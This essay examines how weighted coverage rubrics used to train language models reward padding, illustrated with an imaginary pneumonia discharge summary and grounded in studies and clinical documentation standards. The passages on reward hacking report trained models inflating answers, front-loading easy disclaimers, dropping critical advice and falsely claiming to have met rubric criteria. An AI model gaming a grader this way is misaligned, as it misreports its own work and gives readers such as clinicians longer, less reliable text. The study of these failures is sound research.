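# Why rewarding AI models for coverage produces bloated documents, and how to reward relevance instead

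## Coverage, salience and bloat, with one discharge note as an example

A coverage reward is a score that AI developers use to train language models. They list what a good answer or document should contain, and the score is the share of that list the model's text includes, with important items counting for more. They use such scores in medicine, science and other fields where no answer key can settle whether a piece of writing is good. The score rises with each listed item the model adds, but falls little, if at all, when the model adds material nobody needs. Professional documents are useful largely because somebody chose what to leave out, so a model that learns to maximise coverage may learn to write badly.

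### A patient goes home

Take an imaginary patient who spends a week in hospital with pneumonia. On the last day a hospital doctor writes a discharge summary, the document from which the patient's family doctor learns what happened and what still needs doing. A checklist for this summary has ten facts on it. Four are critical items, meaning facts whose omission could lead the reader to a harmful action, and each is worth 5 points:

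- The patient has started a blood thinner for a clot in the leg and should take it for three months.
- A sputum culture is still growing in the laboratory, and the result is pending.
- A chest scan happened to show a 10-millimetre nodule in the lung, which needs another scan in three months.
- The hospital stopped the patient's blood-pressure tablet because it made the lips and tongue swell.

The other six facts are minor and worth 1 point each: the most oxygen the patient needed (3 litres a minute, and none by discharge), the antibiotic and when the course ended, the part of the lung the pneumonia affected, when the fever settled, the patient's ability to walk unaided, and the flu vaccination a nurse gave on the ward.

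Chatterton, Chen and colleagues (2023) interviewed twenty Californian primary care doctors for *Primary Care Physicians’ Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries*. The four items are treated as critical here because all four kinds were among the facts these doctors wanted and often could not find. The doctors complained of blood thinners with no stated end date, and of drugs removed from the list without a reason, so that nobody could tell whether it was safe to restart them.

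Follow-up fails often enough to support them. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* reports that about 40% of patients leave hospital with at least one test result pending. It opens with a child whose urine culture grew bacteria after the discharging team had lost track of it. The child came back days later with sepsis and needed intensive care. A literature review, *Discharging Patients With Pending Microbiology Cultures*, describes a study in which over 60% of discharging physicians were unaware of the results. *Resource Utilization and Timeliness of Care* followed 23,789 adults with lung nodules of 9 to 30 millimetres found by chance. Within 27 months, 9.9% had a lung cancer diagnosis, but only 63.3% of the whole group had follow-up imaging. *Designing an Adverse Drug Event Reporting System to Prevent Unintentional Reexposures* cites a cohort of elderly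 patients who were in hospital because a drug had harmed them; 27% unintentionally received the same drug again within six months.

These figures make it reasonable to give a pending culture much more weight than a flu vaccination. The exact ratio of five to one is a stipulation, and the figures don't measure how often a missing line in a discharge summary was to blame.

Now suppose that three writers, human or machine, each produce a summary.

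Note A has 8 sentences, which cover all four critical items, one minor item (the oxygen), and nothing else. Two of the sentences are about what the blood thinner is for and when to stop it.

Note B has 40 sentences and contains all ten facts. It also contains the oxygen readings for each day and the ward's standing instructions for blood transfusion. The blood thinner appears three times, first in sentence 23.

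Note C has 10 sentences. It contains all six minor facts, along with the pending culture, the nodule and the stopped tablet, but it omits the blood thinner.

A family doctor could act safely on Note A after a minute's reading, or on Note B with enough time to read it properly. Note C looks carefully written but is dangerous, because a doctor who relied on it might prescribe ibuprofen for a sore knee without knowing that the patient was taking a drug that makes bleeding more likely.

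### How a model learns from a checklist

A language model learns from an enormous amount of writing which fragments of text tend to follow which, and it generates text one fragment at a time. Developers then refine it with reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to the same prompt, each response gets a score (the reward), and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from an answer key in mathematics or a set of tests in programming, but there is no answer key for a discharge summary. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe's survey for general readers, describes how dependence on automatic checks confined the most reliable form of this training to a few domains.

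Developers can write a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for one prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model drew up 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer and labeled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. In one version of the method, these labels had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. A second language model, the grader, read each response and marked every criterion as met or not met. The reward was a simple coverage reward, the weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of all the criteria.

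Most criteria are presence-based, meaning that a response meets them by including something, such as the nodule in a summary. All ten facts on the pneumonia checklist are presence-based. A smaller number of criteria are absence-based, which require a response to avoid something, such as an error or a digression. The Pitfall label marks criteria that guard against common mistakes, such as giving misinformation.

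There are good reasons to work this way. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, models trained with Gunjal and colleagues' best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a grader's overall mark out of ten. Overall marks can also encourage long-windedness. Wolfe lists verbosity bias, a tendency to give longer responses better scores, among the known faults of language models as judges.

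Researchers use two more terms when they assess whether this kind of training has helped. The base model is the model before the reward training. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, often another language model, prefers one model's response to the other's.

### What belongs in a note

Recall is the share of the necessary content that a document includes, and precision is the share of the document's content that belongs there. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines precision for rubric training by dividing a response into units of roughly a sentence and counting those that are both necessary and factually correct.

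Recall and precision can change independently. Deleting the sentence about the pending culture from Note A would lower its recall. Note B includes the sentence "Oxygen rose to 2 litres on day one and 3 litres on day three, then fell to 2 litres on day four." Chatterton and colleagues give almost the same example of what to avoid, and recommend a single statement of the highest oxygen need and the need at discharge. Note B also has that statement, so deleting the daily readings would raise its precision without lowering its recall. A false sentence, such as "The patient should take the blood thinner for life", also lowers precision, however important its subject.

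Ryu and colleagues use recall as another name for rubric coverage, but the two differ slightly. Coverage is recall measured against one list, and the list may be wrong. If whoever wrote the checklist had forgotten the nodule, a summary that left it out could still have full coverage, even though the family doctor would need to know about it.

A sentence is relevant if it bears on a question the reader has to answer. Note B contains the instruction "Transfuse if haemoglobin falls below 7." On the ward, this was relevant every morning. The sentence is true and was important a week ago, but it is irrelevant to the family doctor reading it now, who has no transfusions to order. Several of the doctors in Chatterton and colleagues' interviews objected to this kind of leftover information.

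Salience is a fact's importance relative to the other relevant facts, and it should determine what goes in and what comes first. "A nurse gave the flu vaccination on the ward" is relevant because it saves the patient a second injection, but it is much less salient than the blood thinner. Note B rightly includes the blood thinner but doesn't mention it until sentence 23, which is too late for such a salient fact.

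Can salience be made precise? Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, offers a formula. Let d be the weight of a piece of information in the source documents, and k the strength with which the reader already knows it. Its importance is then

d^α / k^β,

rescaled so that the scores of all the pieces sum to one. The exponents α and β set how much the source and the reader's knowledge each count. The formula captures something that a bare checklist does not, which is that importance depends on the reader. The patient's ten-year history of diabetes may fill the hospital chart, but the family doctor made the diagnosis, so k is high and the summary can pass over it.

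The right choice of d is less clear. On one reading Peyrard suggests, d is how often the information occurs in the source. Suppose the chart mentions oxygen thirty times and the nodule once, and the family doctor knows of neither. With both exponents at 1, the oxygen comes out thirty times as important as the nodule, which is absurd. Peyrard allows for a fix, which is to represent a reader with a particular question by assigning a low k to the information that bears on it. If the question is what to do next, and k for the nodule is a hundredth of k for the oxygen, the nodule scores higher, by 100 to 30. But then whoever supplies the question mostly decides what counts as important.

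Redundancy is text that repeats information already in the same record. "Continues on blood thinner, as above" in Note B is redundant because the reader already has the fact, though it is as relevant and as salient as it was the first time. Peyrard measures redundancy within a summary by how unevenly its content is spread, and it is lowest when every piece of information appears exactly once. Text can also be repeated across documents. The discharge summary goes into the patient's electronic health record, which the US government page *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits* describes as a digital version of the paper chart. Much of that record consists of progress notes, in which clinicians record the patient's condition and treatment at each visit or on each day in hospital. A sentence copied from Monday's progress note into Tuesday's is redundant even if it appears only once in each.

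Bloat is text that takes the reader's time without helping with the reader's task. Redundancy is one form of it. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) defines note bloat as the lengthening of notes with repetitive or clinically unhelpful text. *Note bloat* (Mehta, Rattan and D'Cruz, 2025), a paper about dentistry, refers to unnecessarily lengthy records. Both tie bloat to length, but the important words are "unhelpful" and "unnecessarily". Rule and colleagues grant that longer and more repetitive notes are "not harmful per se".

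A note's length doesn't determine whether it is bloated. If the same patient had spent two months in intensive care, lost the use of both kidneys and gone home on a dozen new drugs, the family doctor might need at least forty sentences. Note C is a quarter of the length of Note B, but a tenth of it is still bloat: "The fever settled on the third day" gives the family doctor nothing to do, though it earns a point because it is on the checklist. A more useful measure than length is reader burden, the time and attention needed to find and understand what matters in a document.

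Brevity also has drawbacks, as a comparison from a Dutch academic hospital suggests. For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which of each pair a language model had written. The model's summaries scored higher for conciseness (a median of 5.0 against 4.5 out of 5) and lower for completeness (4.5 against 5.0), and the total scores did not differ. Yet the physicians' summaries more often had the trust of both their reviewers (95.5% against 85.3%). The total score lets a half-point gain in conciseness cancel a half-point loss in completeness, whether the summary left out a flu vaccination or a blood thinner.

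### Four premises

The argument against coverage rewards has four empirical premises, any of which could turn out to be false.

- Incentive premise: coverage rewards pay for additions.
- Behaviour premise: models trained on such rewards respond by writing more and selecting less.
- Reader premise: longer documents cause readers to miss things.
- Remedy premise: it is possible to write a reward that avoids this.

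The incentive premise is about how the score is calculated and what real rubrics contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts and found 90.2% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 8.6% on absence-based ones. This suggests an incentive to add material, but a model might raise its score by choosing better facts without writing longer responses, so the behaviour premise needs evidence from trained models.

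The reader premise matters most morally. If it is false, bloat is only a nuisance and an expense, and a developer might reasonably accept it for the sake of completeness. It is also the easiest premise to support with a plausible story. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* argues that overworked clinicians may be put off reading a bloated record and so miss findings that need follow-up. That may be true, but Rule and colleagues, who had nearly three million notes, did not link bloat to clinical outcomes, and they say that doing so would take an experiment. The premise is also worded in terms of length, although bloat is the more likely cause of harm.

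Rival remedies have already been proposed. The simplest is a length adjustment, which lowers the scores of responses above a set length and raises the scores of those below it. Ryu and colleagues instead reward precision alongside recall. Either might deal with Note B. Note C is a harder test because it is already short and contains nine of the ten facts.

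## How a coverage reward pays for longer answers

Arithmetic settles most of the incentive premise. Suppose a rubric has n criteria. Criterion i has weight wᵢ, and mᵢ is 1 if the grader marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. As a formula, the coverage reward is

R = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The pneumonia checklist is worth 26 points, 20 for the critical items and 6 for the minor ones. The three notes score as follows.

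| Note | Sentences | Critical items | Minor items | Points | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 21 | 0.81 |
| B | 40 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 26 | 1.00 |
| C | 10 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 21 | 0.81 |

Note B gets a perfect score. The daily oxygen readings and the transfusion instructions cost it nothing, and neither does the late appearance of the blood thinner. Notes A and C tie, although Note C is the one that might lead a doctor to cause a bleed. Note C loses 5 points for omitting the blood thinner and gets all 5 back from minor facts that Note A leaves out. A heavier weight on critical items would break this particular tie, but a longer list of minor facts would restore it. (Some newer rewards don't allow the trade at all.)

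This grading doesn't directly reward length. A writer who had the checklist could fit all ten facts into a dozen sentences and tie with Note B. But only the grader sees the checklist, so the model has to guess what is on it while it writes.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much not knowing the checklist lowers a model's score. A panel of strong graders gave their untrained model about 0.25 on medical prompts, and 0.75 when the checklist was included in its instructions. In one of their training runs, hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning never raised the score without the checklist above 0.38. Evidently, the model could write most of what the rubrics required when it knew what that was.

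### What one more sentence is worth

Suppose the model has a finished draft and could add a sentence. For each presence-based criterion i that the draft doesn't yet meet, let pᵢ be the chance that the new sentence leads the grader to mark it as met. For each absence-based criterion j that the draft still meets, let qⱼ be the chance that the new sentence breaks it. If W is the total weight, the expected change in the score is

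ΔR = (Σ wᵢpᵢ − Σ wⱼqⱼ) / W.

The first sum is never negative. If the rubric has no absence-based criteria, the second sum is zero, so adding a sentence can't lower the expected score. It will usually raise the score a little, since most sentences have some chance of matching a criterion in the rubric.

Note B includes the instruction "Transfuse if haemoglobin falls below 7." If there is a 2% chance that the checklist contains a one-point item about transfusions, this sentence adds 0.02/26, or a little under 0.001, to the expected reward. A human editor would cut it because the family doctor has to read it and can't use it. The formula has no term for the doctor's time, so even this tiny gain favours keeping the sentence.

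The derivation assumes that adding a sentence doesn't change the score of the rest of the draft, which isn't quite right. A new sentence can contradict an earlier one, and a grader may overlook a fact in a long text. Developers also cap the length of responses. These factors limit padding, but the incentive to pad remains below the cap.

A gain of a thousandth of a point can affect training because training compares responses with one another. The experiments below mostly use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, typically 8 or 16, and training favours those that score above the group's average. In its standard form, GRPO also divides the difference between each response's score and the average by the spread of scores in the group.

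If fifteen of sixteen discharge summaries have the content of Note A and the sixteenth adds the flu vaccination, the sixteenth scores 22/26 and the rest score 21/26. The sixteenth is then 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average, so training strongly favors it. If it were instead the only one to mention the blood thinner, which is worth five times as much, it would still be 3.9 standard deviations above average, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The weights matter only when the responses in a group differ in several ways at once.

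*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine and three other domains, gives another reason to expect trivial additions. Two criteria with the same weight earn the same reward, however hard they are to meet. Deciding correctly that a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model can't do reliably, while reminding the patient to drink plenty of water takes none. If each is worth one point, maximising the expected score gives no reason to work on the decision first. As the paper acknowledges, this argument is about what the reward favours and doesn't prove that training will find the easy points.

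### Why few criteria penalise excess

This could change if the second sum in the formula were large. Mahmoud and colleagues' count suggests it is small, with a split of 90.2% to 8.6% in favour of presence-based criteria. Those criteria came from RubricHub, a large public collection of prompts with machine-written rubrics. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, the split is 76.1% to 22.5%.

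In RubricHub, 49.4% of the weight is on specific assertions, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. Another 17.9% is on lists of things to name, such as three symptoms of a disease. Some criteria check that something is absent from the answer, but the published examples are about falsehoods, such as invented eligibility rules, so the weight on irrelevance may be smaller than the total for these criteria.

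A language model sorted the criteria, and one of its categories is debatable because it counts "clear, jargon-free language" as presence-based, although a response meets this criterion largely by leaving jargon out. But even if every style criterion were moved to the other group, RubricHub would still be 78.9% presence-based, with 19.9% in the other group.

Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is that nobody can list everything a response should avoid. A doctor who knows the pneumonia patient could list the ten facts in a few minutes. But to write absence-based criteria that Note B would fail, the same doctor would have to foresee that a model would include transfusion thresholds and daily oxygen readings. Another model might instead explain what pneumonia is, or mention a normal ankle X-ray from 2011.

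*Rubrics as Rewards* contains some evidence of this difficulty. A model that Gunjal and colleagues trained without their Pitfall criteria scored 37.2% on HealthBench, the same as one trained with them. They suggest that language models write weak Pitfall criteria because foreseeing likely errors takes human expertise.

The rubric-writing model's instructions point to another cause. They required every medical pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A pitfall that begins "Does not mention" is really a presence-based criterion, since a response avoids it by mentioning the thing. In the sample rubric, on correcting acid in the blood, the only pitfall is failing to mention the risks of correcting it too fast, so a response avoids the penalty by getting longer. The instructions list brevity under Optional, the lowest category, and only for questions where "brevity is valued".

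One could instead add a general criterion, such as "avoids unnecessary detail", which requires no foresight. Suppose the pneumonia checklist gains this as an eleventh criterion, worth v points. Note A meets it and Note B doesn't, so their scores become (21 + v)/(26 + v) and 26/(26 + v). Note A scores higher only if v is more than 5, which would make avoiding unnecessary detail worth more points than the blood thinner. The criterion is also all-or-nothing. Note B loses the v points with its first unnecessary sentence, and after that qⱼ is zero and further padding doesn't lower its score.

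### The gains that made rubrics popular

Rubric training can still produce substantial gains. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, which introduced the method in the form discussed here, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. Besides the gain of up to 31% on HealthBench, their best variant beat training on a grader's overall mark by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions.

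A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. A model trained to imitate expert answers scored 20.4%. Training on a grader's overall mark gave 23.9%, and letting the grader see a reference answer raised that to 31.7%. Training on rubrics gave 35.9%, or 32.0% when the model that wrote the rubrics had no reference answer. So about two thirds of the rubrics' advantage over an overall mark given without a reference answer remained when the rubrics were also written without one.

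HealthBench is a poor test of whether the answers got better because its own score is close to a coverage score, with three quarters of the weight on criteria that check whether something is present. A model that had learned only to include more would do well on it, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that evaluations of frontier models on HealthBench now penalise longer answers. The same problem affects another of Gunjal and colleagues' comparisons, in which a fixed rubric of four general criteria, including concision, did worse on HealthBench than rubrics written for each prompt. They attribute this to the missing detail and may be right, but a test that mostly counts inclusions could hardly have shown a benefit from concision.

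The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but harder to attribute to length. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so padding an answer can't raise its score. The model must have learned something besides length from its rubrics. The best variant also wasn't strictly a coverage reward. Its grader read the whole checklist and gave one mark out of ten, which worked better overall than adding up the weights.

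### What Mahmoud and colleagues found

In May 2026 Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom also wrote *Rubrics as Rewards*, published the most detailed study of how this kind of training goes wrong. They wanted to separate two faults. One is grader error, where the grader marks a criterion as met when the response doesn't meet it. The other is an incomplete rubric, where the grader may be right about every criterion but the list leaves out things that matter. Note B does contain all ten facts, so its perfect score is due to an incomplete rubric.

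The instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B was trained on RubricHub prompts in four runs, one for each pairing of subject (medicine or science) with grader (the weak GPT-4o-mini or the strong GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three then-frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the reference. The weak grader agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

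The weak grader made frequent errors. Early in the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected about 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit, and that share rose by roughly 25 percentage points during training. The grader often gave full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion or only implied a claim. The model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the grader's own scores kept rising. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

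*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder version of the same fault. During training, a model increasingly claimed that its response satisfied the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation was missing, and the grader could reward the claim. A search for such phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses from late in training. These claims are also bloat, because they lengthen the response without adding any information about the question.

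The medical run with the strong grader shows that the rubric was incomplete. The three panel models compared the trained model's responses with the base model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. On 304 of the 432 prompts where both comparisons produced a clear majority, the panel favoured the trained model when given the rubric and the base model otherwise.

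The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. On average, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but lower on factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (by 1.10) and conciseness (by 2.91, from 5.71 to 2.80). Safety scores barely changed. All three judges agreed on the direction of the other four changes.

During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence-based criteria that responses met, counted by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, while specific factual assertions rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. This is roughly what we would expect if models learn to earn the easiest points first, since the same disclaimer fits almost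 any medical question.

The longer responses also contained more false claims. Among responses to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were incorrect barely changed with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The model made more claims and a similar fraction of them were wrong, so it doesn't seem to have become less reliable sentence by sentence.

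### Would better graders solve the problem?

Some of Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that better graders reward padding less. GPT-5.4, one member of the panel, judged overall quality without a rubric. By its scores, training with the weak grader lowered quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, while training with the strong grader lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. Graders are improving quickly, and if this trend continued, the next generation might stop rewarding padding.

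The medical comparison is good evidence against that. The strong grader already matched medical experts' verdicts on single criteria about as well as the panel models did, and the panel models still preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric. If the panel had assigned the rewards, the longer responses would most likely still have scored higher. Better grading could not help in the pneumonia case, because Note B's score is already correct. In the science run with the strong grader, which came closest to parity of the four runs, the trained model still won only 37.6% of the comparisons that GPT-5.4 made without a rubric.

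The size of these effects is uncertain, and the evidence linking them to the balance of criteria is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model on rubrics with more absence-based weight, though they call this an obvious next step. They trained only once in each setting, so we don't know how much a second run would have differed. The model was also small. When they repeated the medical run with the weak grader on models two and four times the size, grader error grew in much the same way, but the reversal between judges with and without the rubric comes from the smallest model.

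A bigger worry is that the judges were all language models. The team found reasonable agreement between the panel and medical and science experts, but they tested only whether a response met a single criterion, not which of two responses was better. The judges without the rubric also had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are sensible, but they tilt the comparison towards the base model. The direction of the result deserves more confidence than the figure of 78.4%.

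The same trained model's ratings fell less on HealthBench prompts, by 1.38 points for conciseness, 0.27 for relevance and 0.24 for overall quality. A simple explanation is that responses to these prompts grew less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the weaker effect as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics can't explain the ratings from judges who had no rubric, since the model was trained on RubricHub in either case.

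### Editing answers to see what pays

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to testing the incentive premise directly. Before any training, its researchers edited the base model's answers to 300 medical prompts in set ways and measured how the coverage reward changed. The figures below are in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for | +22.7 |
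| Name a concrete item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

The paraphrase doesn't change the meaning, so changes of about a point are probably noise. By that standard, none of the four additions lowered the reward and two raised it a good deal, as the formula predicts for rubrics with little absence-based weight. The last entry is the most worrying. Removing the most important advice lowered the reward by less than a point, so an answer could drop that advice, name one extra item and earn a higher reward.

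The pneumonia checklist is much stricter than this. Deleting the blood thinner from Note B would lower the note's score by 5/26, or 19 points. But that checklist has only ten items and gives the critical ones five times the weight of the rest. The medical rubrics in this study had around thirty criteria, so a vital recommendation could easily be a small fraction of the total score.

The study then trained models on these rewards, with three runs for each setting, which partly addresses the worry about single runs. Qwen3-4B's coverage on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The researchers also scored each model on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Qwen3-4B's score on these criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and the score of a model twice its size fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early. When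 the team repeated the smaller model's training, its score dropped by about 20 points in the first 50 of 300 steps.

After training, the answers were about four times as long. One trained model answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the referral not be so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care. Ryu and colleagues also found that judges preferred the base model to one trained on a coverage reward.

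*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' diagnosis, attributing the problem less to gaps in the list than to adding separate scores, which lets minor items make up for a missing critical one. Its main evidence is that grouping related criteria so that they had to be met together, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the loss. This shows that an incomplete list isn't the only cause, but two thirds of the loss remained, and a rubric with too few penalties could explain much of that. The two explanations are also compatible. Note C ties with Note A because the scores are added together, and Note B beats Note A because the list has no penalty for its extra thirty sentences.

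The study also gives a reason to distrust any single model judge. Two judges compared answers from the base model and the trained one without seeing a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the base model, in 65.7% and 93.6% of the comparisons they decided. In science, one judge preferred the base model in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges evidently disagreed about whether the added completeness was worth the loss of focus. A single judge's assessment of science answers, including GPT-5.4's in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, may therefore reflect the judge's preferences as much as the quality of the answers.

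### Training that did not produce padding

Rewarding extra material doesn't always make a model's writing worse. In the same study, the rubrics for writing tasks rewarded unrequested material almost as much as the medical ones did (18.9 points against 22.7). Yet both judges preferred the trained model's writing in nearly every comparison, and its score for focus and fit to the request rose by 16 points. The researchers don't know why. Perhaps a small model's stories and essays are so thin that extra material improves them.

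Changing the reward can also make answers shorter. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) examines rewards based only on avoiding unsupported claims. In some early runs, responses shrank sharply within a few training steps, because a shorter answer has fewer chances to include an unsupported claim. In the formula, the first sum is then zero and every new sentence risks a penalty, so a blank discharge summary would get full marks.

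The most direct counterexample comes from *Health-SCORE*, in which Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained models on the part of HealthBench that deals with health data. Its tasks include turning a parent's account of an illness into a structured note. The original model's answers averaged 683 tokens (the fragments of text that a model generates one at a time). The average fell to 425 after training on the physicians' rubrics, and to 364 after training on the team's own set of reusable criteria.

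One of those reusable criteria is against answers that are long, redundant or full of unnecessary detail, and another is against inventing clinical information. The reward also subtracted a point whenever a response did what a negative criterion described. But the physicians' rubrics shortened answers too, and the tasks themselves may have helped. When a prompt already contains everything that belongs in the note, an added sentence is unlikely to earn credit and has a fair chance of being fabricated.

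In one example, about a child with an ear infection, the original model's note suggested that the examination might have found a bulging eardrum, which nobody had reported, and added its own advice about painkillers and warning signs. It scored −0.25. The trained model took a few lines to write down what the parent had said, and scored 0.82. Yang and colleagues warn that short answers can still exploit a rubric, for instance by using stock phrases that a grader can easily spot. Even so, their results suggest that the behaviour premise should be narrower. It is well supported for medical questions where there are many things one might say and the rubric mostly lists things to include, but much less so where the source material limits what belongs in the document and the rubric penalises going beyond it.

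## What a professional record is meant to leave out

In Yang and colleagues' tasks, nearly everything that belonged in the note was already in the prompt, so the model had few choices to make about what to include. The pneumonia patient's hospital chart, by contrast, might contain thousands of true statements, most of which don't belong in the discharge summary. Professional bodies have published detailed advice on what to select, and the same problem has come up in securities law and the philosophy of language.

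### Discharge summaries

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *National guidelines for presentation of electronic discharge summaries* (2025) describe a discharge summary as "curated health information". Clinicians consulted by the Commission complained about irrelevant or repetitive text and about scrolling through several pages to find what mattered. Under the 2017 edition, recommendations to the family doctor could end up several pages down, so the new edition puts them near the top, just after the diagnoses. Test results go last because they can fill pages, and only relevant ones should be included. The account of the hospital stay should be concise, and doctors shouldn't paste it in from their progress notes. Note B breaks several of these rules, since it includes daily oxygen readings and mentions the blood thinner in sentence 23.

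Yet the Commission also wants some facts stated twice. A pending result belongs both with the test results and in the recommendations. If a doctor stops a drug because of a bad reaction, the reaction belongs both in the list of stopped drugs and under allergies, so the pneumonia patient's swollen lips would appear in two places. Repetition is usually bloat, but here it is useful, because a doctor who opens the summary a year later to check for allergies may never look at the list of stopped drugs. A reward that penalised every repeated fact would wrongly penalise this one.

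England's standard, the Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB)'s *Transfer of Care*, divides the summary into 22 sections. Six are mandatory, ten are required where the information is available, and six are optional. The NHS's *Transfer of Care* (2022) notice set 31 October 2022 as the deadline for full compliance. The clinical summary is mandatory, but it should be "a brief description of the episode of care". Test results are optional, and NHS Digital's guidance for software developers, *Gives information about Investigation Results section*, recommends including only those that are important or relevant to the family doctor, if possible.

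These labels don't rank sections by importance. Medications are optional too, while the details of the person who filled in the form are mandatory. A summary could have every mandatory section and still omit the blood thinner, although the instruction to stop it after three months arguably belongs under requested actions, which are mandatory. A list of sections, like a rubric, is useful for checking that something is there, but the doctor still has to choose the facts that go in each section.

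*What do readers need?* (Unnewehr, Siemen and colleagues, 2025) asked 106 outpatient doctors in Germany to rate 43 features of the discharge summaries they receive, on a scale where anything above 4 counted as very important. Diagnoses came first, at 4.76, and pending results scored 4.21. "All results, not just relevant ones" scored 3.06, below the average of 3.36 for all features. In open-ended answers, the doctors asked for important results only, without normal findings or repeats. But they also asked for a complete medical history and for shorter summaries that omit nothing, and it is hard to see how one document could meet all these requests.

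### Handoffs and progress notes

In a handoff, one clinician passes responsibility for a patient to another, for example at the end of a shift. Hospitals teach set formats for this. SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. The patient's history is only one part of each format. I-PASS begins with how sick the patient is, which a doctor taking over twenty patients needs to know first.

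Progress notes have traditionally followed a format called SOAP: the patient's own account (subjective), the examination and tests (objective), the assessment and the plan. *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes* (Frayha, 2025) describes an alternative called APSO, which moves the assessment and plan to the top. APSO would move Note B's blood thinner up from sentence 23, but it removes nothing, so the reader would still have forty sentences to read. The new order is still an improvement, though a coverage reward doesn't measure it.

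Frayha also argues that paper made clinicians decide what was important before they wrote, because nobody expected a handwritten note to fill several pages. Electronic templates removed that limit by importing whole blocks of laboratory results. Frayha cites an experiment in which medical students received a lesson in note-writing and a shorter template with little automatic content. Their notes were 35% shorter than the control group's and were rated more up to date, accurate, organised and comprehensible. The lesson may have helped as much as the template, and good ratings don't establish that patients did better. But if the omitted material had been important, leaving it out would probably have lowered the ratings.

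### Succinctness as a score

The last three of those adjectives, along with "up to date", come from the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes as widely adopted. Clinicians use it to rate a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) describes a succinct note as "brief, to the point, and without redundancy" and a thorough note as one that "documents all the issues of importance to the patient".

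This definition of thoroughness requires only the issues of importance, so Note A could be thorough in eight sentences if the four critical items are those issues. But the instrument doesn't list the issues, so the rater must judge what they are. Adding up the nine ratings also allows the same trade between completeness and conciseness as in the Dutch comparison of discharge summaries.

In *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (2012), Stetson, Bakken and colleagues tested the instrument on nine notes with groups of 7 and 24 physicians. Agreement between raters was high (0.83, where 1 is perfect), but Stetson and colleagues concluded that separate tools were needed alongside the PDQI-9 to measure redundancy.

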